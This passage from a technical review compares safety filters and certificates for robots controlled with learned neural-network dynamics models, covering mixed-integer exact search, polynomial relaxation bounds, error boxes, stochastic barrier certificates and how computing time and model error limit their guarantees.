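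| Shooting, 1,000 actions | 0.129 | 0.021 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| Shooting, 10,000 actions | 0.041 | 0.209 | 1.002 | 0.283 |
| Shooting, 100,000 actions | 0.012 | 2.084 | 10.063 | 2.822 |
| Ipopt | 1.871 | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.033 |

Ipopt was fast because it quickly got stuck in local optima. Using ten times as many samples in shooting reduced the error only about threefold. At that rate, shooting would need around 10¹⁷ samples per step to match the mixed-integer program.

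A safety filter rarely needs the optimal action, because a randomly sampled action that passes the barrier test is just as safe under the network model. Exact search is still useful because it finds a passing action even if the allowed region is tiny, and it can prove when none exists.

The second test added a safety constraint. The vehicle had to avoid an obstacle in 100 random tasks and follow a moving target within a range of distances in another 100. A task succeeded if the vehicle broke no constraint and always had an action that satisfied the safety condition. When no action did, the controller relaxed the condition with a slack variable.

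| Task and barrier | Success | Constraint broken | No passing action at some step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance, original | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoidance, hand-tuned | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| Avoidance, learned | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Following, original | 43% | 56% | 57% |
| Following, hand-tuned | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Following, learned | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The original barriers, which use distance alone, failed every avoidance task, partly because Wei and Liu chose starting states from which the distance barrier runs out of safe actions. With the hand-tuned barriers, the vehicle never broke a constraint, so all the failures came from steps where no action satisfied the barrier condition. The learned barriers succeeded in all 100 independent tasks, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

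### Safe on the network

To avoid model mismatch, Wei and Liu simulated each trajectory with the same network that the controller used for its predictions. The zero violations therefore confirm that the solver enforced its constraints and that the tuned barrier left it a feasible action. They do not show that the controller would be safe on a real vehicle, or even under the unicycle equations that produced the training data. Wei and Liu state that the computed actions may be unsafe under the actual dynamics.

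The networks' average error in the predicted rate of change was 0.138 to 0.150, many orders of magnitude larger than the optimisation error of 10⁻⁸. An error of 0.15 in the acceleration alone can change the predicted dh/dt of the learned avoidance barrier by about 0.6. If the model error had a known bound, the vehicle would stay in an enlarged set (see *How model error breaks a per-step safety guarantee*), but the average error does not provide that bound.

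Solving the program exactly does not reduce this error. An exact solution computed with a model of a level floor could still drive the robot on the sloping floor into the wall.

Exact search may make some model errors more dangerous. Tjeng and colleagues used the encoding to search for images that a network misclassifies. For 4.38% of the handwritten digits they tested on one network, they found such an image nearby. A controller uses the same encoding to search for actions that the network predicts to be safe. If the network wrongly predicts that an unusual action is safe, that action satisfies every constraint. The solver will choose it whenever it is the allowed action closest to the proposed one, whereas a local search might never find it.

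Later work by some of the same researchers, *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), also gives guarantees only for the network. The method divides the state space into boxes rather than choosing a formula for h. For each box, it looks for an action that takes every state in the box back into the remaining boxes. It discards the boxes for which it finds none and repeats until the set stops shrinking. In a lane-keeping task with two state variables, this took 27 rounds and 5,478 mixed-integer programs. The controller is then recursively feasible, provided the vehicle moves as the network predicts. The paper leaves model mismatch to future work.

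### Solve time and control rate

A program with N undecided units has 2ᴺ possible patterns of zeros and ones. Network I has 100 ReLU units, which gives up to about 10³⁰ patterns. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with N.

Solvers usually use branch and bound to avoid checking most of the patterns. In the steering example, once the solver has found the left turn with a correction of 0.35, it can discard any group of patterns whose smallest possible correction is larger. To estimate that smallest correction, it temporarily lets the undecided variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve.

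This estimate is more accurate when the ranges are narrower. For the unit with a range of −1 to 3, the relaxed inequalities allow an output of up to 1.5 at s = 1, where the true output is 1. If the range were −10 to 30, they would allow up to 8.25, and the solver could discard far fewer patterns. In one of Tjeng and colleagues' tests, calculating the ranges for all possible images instead of only the allowed changes to one image increased the average solving time from 0.08 to 56 seconds. A controller can also keep its ranges narrow, because it knows the current state and only the action can vary.

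Even exact ranges do not make the relaxation tight for a whole network. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example of a unit that outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the unit outputs 0, but the relaxed inequalities allow 0.25.

Wei and Liu say that their method scales well with the number of state and action variables if the number of units stays the same. However, they tested it with only two action variables, which makes the problem easier. With the state fixed, each unit in the first layer switches along a line in the plane of possible actions, and 50 lines divide a plane into at most 1,276 regions. With six action variables, as on the Walker robot, 50 units can create about 18 million regions. Solving time need not grow in proportion, but the result for two action variables may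 not hold for more.

Wei and Liu also timed networks of different sizes, stopping at 2 seconds per step.

| Network | Average prediction error | Time per step (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 50 units | 0.275 | 0.033 |
| 2 layers of 100 units | 0.198 | 0.098 |
| 2 layers of 300 units | 0.190 | 0.696 |
| 3 layers of 50 units | 0.150 | 0.340 |
| 3 layers of 100 units | 0.138 | 1.654 |
| 4 layers of 50 units | 0.141 | 0.884 |
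| 4 layers of 100 units | 0.133 | more than 2 |

They regard 2 seconds as the limit for real-time control, but at top speed the vehicle covers 4 units of distance in that time. A controller that acts ten times a second could use only the two smallest networks, and the larger of those would barely qualify, since these times are averages and individual runs may take longer. The smallest networks are also the least accurate, so a filter that allowed for model error would need a wider margin with them.

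Hu and colleagues timed the method again with tighter ranges. Each step took about 0.3 seconds with three layers of 100 units, but with four layers it took 151 to 226 seconds for collision avoidance and 40 to 53 seconds for following. Li and colleagues' lane-keeping controller, whose network had only 12 hidden units, planned five steps ahead in 7.4 milliseconds, well within its 0.1-second time step. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *BaB-ND* that mixed-integer methods do not scale to large networks or long planning horizons.

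Reinforcement learning adds to the computing time because the filter has to run throughout training. At 0.364 seconds per step, solving for a million steps would take about 100 hours. An agent that keeps retraining its dynamics network may also have to retune the barrier each time, since the tuning holds only for the old network. Tuning the barrier once took 4.57 hours in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The section *Allowing for error in neural dynamics and cutting the computing time* covers faster approximations and *System-level Safety Guard* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), which adds sets of possible prediction errors to the mixed-integer program.

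## Allowing for error in neural dynamics and cutting the computing time

Wei and Liu's exact search can take minutes per step on a four-layer network, and it treats the network's prediction as the robot's true next state. Hu and colleagues replace the exact network with bounds that a solver can handle quickly. *System-level Safety Guard* keeps the exact search but allows for error in the prediction.

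### Bounds in place of binary variables

Exact search is slow because every binary variable gives the solver two cases. Hu and colleagues' method, BOND, has no binary variables. For a unit with input s and output y, it keeps the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ s and adds a polynomial upper bound on y.

To construct a ceiling of degree K, BOND calculates the unit's output at K + 1 evenly spaced inputs across its range. It then averages these outputs with binomial weights, chosen so that the same average of the inputs equals s. The graph of max(0, s) never bends downwards, so an average of outputs cannot be lower than the output at the average input. The ceiling is therefore valid over the whole range. For the unit from the previous section, with inputs between −1 and 3, the ceilings are

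degree 1: y ≤ 0.75(s + 1),

degree 2: y ≤ (s + 1)(s + 9)/16.

At s = 1, the true output is 1 and the ceilings are 1.5 and 1.25. At s = 0, the true output is 0 and the ceilings are 0.75 and 0.56.

The straight-line upper bound is the same relaxation that a mixed-integer solver uses to discard groups of cases. BOND solves only one relaxed problem, which takes just a linear or quadratic program. The quadratic upper bound is tighter, but the region below it is not convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum.

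For any action, carrying these bounds through all the layers gives lower and upper limits on the network's prediction of each state variable's next value.

### Why the worst case must pass

The bounds can make a controller unsafe if the solver is free to pick any value between them. The robot steering around a pole needs a next h of at least 0.45, and its network predicts

h(next) = 0.2 + 0.5 max(0, u) + max(0, −u).

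For a proposed u = 0.1, the two units actually output 0.1 and 0, which gives h = 0.25. The linear upper bounds allow outputs of up to 0.55 and 0.45, which would give h = 0.925. If the solver is free to choose these values, it accepts the proposal and steers the robot into the pole.

BOND therefore requires the lowest h within the bounds to meet the barrier condition. If the lowest value passes, so does the network's prediction. In the example, the lowest value is 0.25, so the action fails the condition. In a simulation by Hu and colleagues, the relaxed controller hit an obstacle with the ordinary constraint but avoided it with the worst-case constraint.

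Loose bounds also rule out safe actions, so a barrier tuned for the exact network may leave no action available. BOND repeats Wei and Liu's evolutionary tuning with a stricter test, in which a sampled state counts as a failure unless some action satisfies the barrier condition in the worst case. The surplus needed to cover the states between samples grows by 2L_h EΔt, where E is the largest error that the bounds introduce into the predicted rate of change. Tuning took 19.4 hours, about four times as long as for the ordinary barrier.

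The proof requires the true lowest value of h, but the implementation estimates it by sampling. If the samples miss the minimum, an unsafe action can pass the barrier check.

### Speed gained and accuracy lost

Hu and colleagues compared BOND with the mixed-integer method on the simulated unicycle, averaging over ten runs of about 100 steps each. The task was to avoid an obstacle, with a quadratic tracking objective. The error in the table is the distance between the next state the solver planned and the one the network then produced. It is about 10⁻⁹ for the mixed-integer method.

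| Network | Mixed-integer time (s) | Degree 1 time (s) | Degree 1 error | Degree 2 time (s) | Degree 2 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 100 units | 0.058 | 0.009 | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| 3 layers of 100 units | 0.338 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.577 | 0.019 |
| 4 layers of 100 units | 226 | 0.211 | 0.040 | 2.05 | 0.027 |

With straight-line ceilings, BOND was about 7 times faster than exact search on the smallest network and 1,000 times faster on the largest. Quadratic ceilings reduced the error by a third or more but were slower than exact search on the three-layer network. As layers get wider, BOND's computing time grows roughly in proportion, while exact search's grows exponentially. BOND's errors also grow, because the bounds become looser.

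These errors make the vehicle follow its path less closely, but they do not make it unsafe under the network's dynamics as long as the worst-case constraint holds. Hu and colleagues leave the mismatch between the network's dynamics and the vehicle's to future work.

### Error boxes in the mixed-integer program

*System-level Safety Guard* (Li et al.) allows for errors in the measured state, the executed action and the network's prediction. Each error has a known maximum for every variable, so its possible values form a box.

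For a given measurement and command, the true state and the executed action lie in a box of possible inputs to the network. Each unit therefore receives an interval of inputs instead of a single number, and the program carries both ends of the interval from layer to layer. For each unit, three binary variables, exactly one of which equals 1, indicate whether the interval lies below zero, includes zero or lies above zero.

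The last layer gives a box of predicted next states, which the program widens by the prediction error. The widened box must not overlap any obstacle. Obstacles are also boxes, so two boxes need only be separate along one axis, and further binary variables select the axis and the side. Among the commands that meet this condition, the solver picks the one that minimises the greatest distance from any state in the box to the reference state.

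If the program has a solution and every error stays within its box, the robot's true next state is safe. This guarantee applies to the real system, unlike any that Wei and Liu's method can provide, but it covers only one step. The program requires only that the next state be safe, as a barrier condition with η = 1 does, so nothing slows the robot's approach to an obstacle. The robot may reach a state where the program has no solution, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they do not guarantee recursive feasibility.

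With a smaller η, one can convert the box into an uncertainty margin on h. Suppose a robot controlled by acceleration commands approaches a wall. Let h = z − 0.5v, where z is the gap in metres and v is the closing speed in metres per second. The network predicts z = 0.60 and v = 0.80 at the next step, so the predicted h is 0.20. If the gap may be off by up to 0.02 and the speed by up to 0.10, the worst corner of the box has z = 0.58 and v = 0.90, which gives h = 0.13. With a current h of 0.20 and η = 0.1, the next h must be at least 0.18, so the predicted state meets the condition but the worst corner does not.

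For a linear h, the margin is the sum of the errors, each multiplied by the absolute value of its coefficient in h. Here the margin is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.07. The speed error contributes 0.05 of this, so a better speed prediction would help more than a better position prediction. RL-CBF's margin has the same form, with β standard deviations in place of the fixed errors. If h is curved, as the distance to a round pole is, the worst point within the error bounds may not be a corner.

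### Two simulated mazes

Li and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots. The first could move up to 0.25 units along each axis per step. They built its network by hand to add the command to the position. Each error box allowed 0.05 units in either direction, so the robot could end up 0.15 units from its intended position along each axis, more than half its longest step. It still passed through a maze without a collision, and each solve took 0.16 seconds on average.

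The second robot was a car-like vehicle with a 5 m wheelbase, modeled by a learned network with hidden layers of 8 and 4 units. The prediction box allowed errors of 2 cm in each position coordinate and 1.5 degrees in heading. A heading error of that size shifts a point 5 m ahead by 13 cm, much more than the position allowance. The vehicle avoided every obstacle in simulation, but each solve took 0.14 seconds on average, longer than the 0.1-second time step, so the method would be too slow to control a real vehicle at that rate.

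### Where an error bound comes from

For the vehicle, Li and colleagues set the prediction box to the network's largest error on its training data. This maximum may be too small, because training reduces the errors on those data. Held-out data avoid this bias but still bound the error only with some probability.

Suppose an engineer takes the largest of N held-out errors and the robot then makes M predictions. If all N + M errors are exchangeable, the largest of them is equally likely to be any one. The chance that some new error exceeds the held-out maximum is therefore M/(N + M). For a run of 1,000 steps, this is 50% with 1,000 held-out errors and 9% with 10,000. (*Neural ensembles and Bayesian networks as sources of the margin* explains why consecutive steps and changing policies violate exchangeability.)

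A low average error is even weaker evidence. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec et al., 2025) examines a network that predicts 50 steps of a system with two state variables and known equations. The network's mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045. The paper's verification method certified that the error stays below 0.1 in 99.03% of the region, but found two starting states near a corner where the error exceeds 0.1. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that training data often include few states near corners. A policy that moves into such a corner would encounter errors that did not show up in validation.

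Their method divides the region into boxes and bounds the true dynamics in each box between two linear functions. A network verifier then searches for a point where the network differs from the dynamics by more than ε. If the bounds are too loose to determine whether such a point exists, the method splits the box. One can derive the linear functions with calculus if the equations are known, or from measurements and a Lipschitz constant if they are not.

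The Lipschitz argument bounds the network's error at untested state-action pairs. Let L_f be the most that the true next state can change per unit of change in the state or action, and let L_N be the same for the network's prediction. If every state-action pair is within a distance D of a tested one, the error is at most the largest measured error plus (L_f + L_N)D.

The difficulty is the number of tests. Suppose each variable ranges from −1 to 1 and is tested at the centres of equal cells 0.1 wide, so that no value is more than 0.05 from a tested one. One variable needs 20 tests. Six variables, such as the unicycle's four state variables and two actions, need 20⁶, or 64 million. At 50 transitions per second, these would take about 15 days, even if the robot could start each test in exactly the right state, including unsafe states. If L_f + L_N = 2, the engineer would still have to add 0.1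 to the largest measured error.

In return, the bound holds for any policy that stays within the tested region. However, it requires a value for L_f, and finite data cannot confirm that value, just as they cannot confirm a Gaussian process's norm bound.

Physical knowledge can limit a model's error in states that nobody has tested. For example, knowing that a car's mass is between 1,500 and 2,000 kg limits the error in its predicted acceleration at speeds it has never driven. The limit holds under any policy, as long as the physical assumptions hold. Knowing the mass range would not help on ice, where the tyres can no longer deliver the commanded force.

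*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses a different kind of physical knowledge. In a monotone system, a larger state now never leads to a smaller one later. If a traffic queue behaves this way, and a queue of 10 cars grows to 12 while one of 14 grows to 15, then a queue of 12 must end up between 12 and 15. The paper proves that if every state above an unsafe one is also unsafe, a monotone system is safe exactly when a monotone barrier exists. Selected simulator queries can then replace dense sampling.

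An engineer can also choose the error bound before training the network. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) designs a controller that tolerates errors up to a chosen bound, then trains a network to imitate it until the network's error is provably within that bound. The original controller is slow because it solves an optimisation problem to find each action, but an engineer can run it on a computer for any chosen state and compare its action with the network's. By contrast, a dynamics network imitates the robot itself, whose behaviour an engineer can only measure.

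### Certificates computed before the robot moves

A safety filter solves a problem at every step, but if the controller is fixed, an engineer can prove safety in advance and run no filter. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) does this for a network that represents the robot and its controller together, with Gaussian noise added to each prediction.

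Their barrier, with its sign reversed, satisfies the same condition as Majumdar and colleagues', in which h can fall by at most c per step on average. The bound on the probability of failure therefore grows by c with each step.

To find h, Mazouz and colleagues divide the safe set into regions and calculate linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output in each. They then look for a polynomial that satisfies the condition for every output between the bounds. The search uses sums of squares, which are never negative. If a solver can write the surplus in each condition as such a sum, the condition holds throughout the region. Finding the coefficients is a convex problem.

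Deeper networks have looser bounds and so weaker guarantees. For a pendulum with 480 regions and 64 units per layer, the guaranteed probability of safety fell from 0.995 with one hidden layer to 0.919 with two, 0.788 with three and 0.124 with five. Using more regions helps but takes longer. For a cart balancing a pole, with four state variables and one hidden layer, 3,840 regions gave a guaranteed probability of 0.599 after almost four hours. For a wheeled robot with five state variables, the guaranteed probability was zero even with 1,728 regions.

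These probabilities apply to a single step, as the published values of c show. With three hidden layers, the pendulum's c is 0.211, so the same barrier provides no guarantee from the fifth step on. A barrier optimised for a longer run might do better.

Where c is too large, Mazouz and colleagues add a correction whose effect on the next state is known and linear. For each region, they use a linear program to find a correction that moves the predicted state towards the point where h is highest. This reduced c to 10⁻⁶ in every test that used linear bounds, so 1,000 steps would add only 0.001 to the failure bound. In the test with the two-layer pendulum model and 480 regions, only 24% of the regions needed the correction.

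The certificate is valid only if the network is correct apart from independent noise. A fixed prediction error has the same effect at every step, so extending the certificate to the real robot would require a separate bound on that error.

Later work has tried to make such certificates less conservative. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2024) builds the barrier from pieces, using a link between barriers and dynamic programming. It notes that neural network barriers depend on network verification, which scales poorly. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) lets the barrier change over time, which gives tighter bounds. Its simulations cover ten steps.

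### How large the networks have become

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves safety for the first K steps instead of looking for an invariant set. A verifier calculates a box that contains every state the robot could reach after k steps. Training penalises the policy when this box overlaps the unsafe set, and k increases gradually. The algorithm stores starting regions that came close to failing, because an update that improves the policy at step 20 may make it unsafe at step 10. If no single policy works for all starting states, the algorithm trains several and assigns each to the states for which that policy is provably safe.

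In five driving and drone tasks, this method verified up to ten times as many steps as earlier methods. The robot needs no filter during those steps, but the proof holds only up to step K and assumes that the ReLU network matches the true system exactly. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) adds conformal error sets to a similar analysis of a learned network. Another network predicts the size of these sets, so the policy can learn to avoid places where the error is large.

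Much larger networks are practical for planning without a safety proof. Shen and colleagues tested planning with different network sizes and horizons. A mixed-integer solver found no solution within 300 seconds in 27 of 36 settings, while their planner handled a network with over 500,000 parameters and a horizon of 20 steps. The planner repeatedly splits the range of possible actions and discards the parts that look unpromising. To save time, it estimates the units' ranges from sampled actions, so its bounds may be wrong. This is acceptable when searching for good plans, but a barrier condition needs bounds that hold for every action.

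By 2026, planners could compute valid bounds in real time. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) approximates the dynamics with a linear model along a planned path. A neural network verifier bounds the approximation error close to the path, where it is small. The planner also chooses feedback corrections that keep the robot near the path, and it requires the whole tube of possible states to be safe. On a graphics processor, it ran up to 67 times per second. The tests included systems with up to 168 state variables, and the dynamics models were equations for some systems and neural networks for others. The method allows for a bounded disturbance, which can represent model error if the engineer knows a bound on that error.

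The largest network that Mathiesen and colleagues analysed had five layers of 1,024 units and 4.2 million parameters. They trained a network with 67,000 parameters to imitate it on a system with three state variables, then checked that the two never differ by more than 0.6, or 1% of each variable's range. A controller could use the small network and add 0.6 to the large one's error bound. The check took 89 hours and covered 3.5 million boxes. An agent would have to repeat the check each time it retrains its dynamics model.
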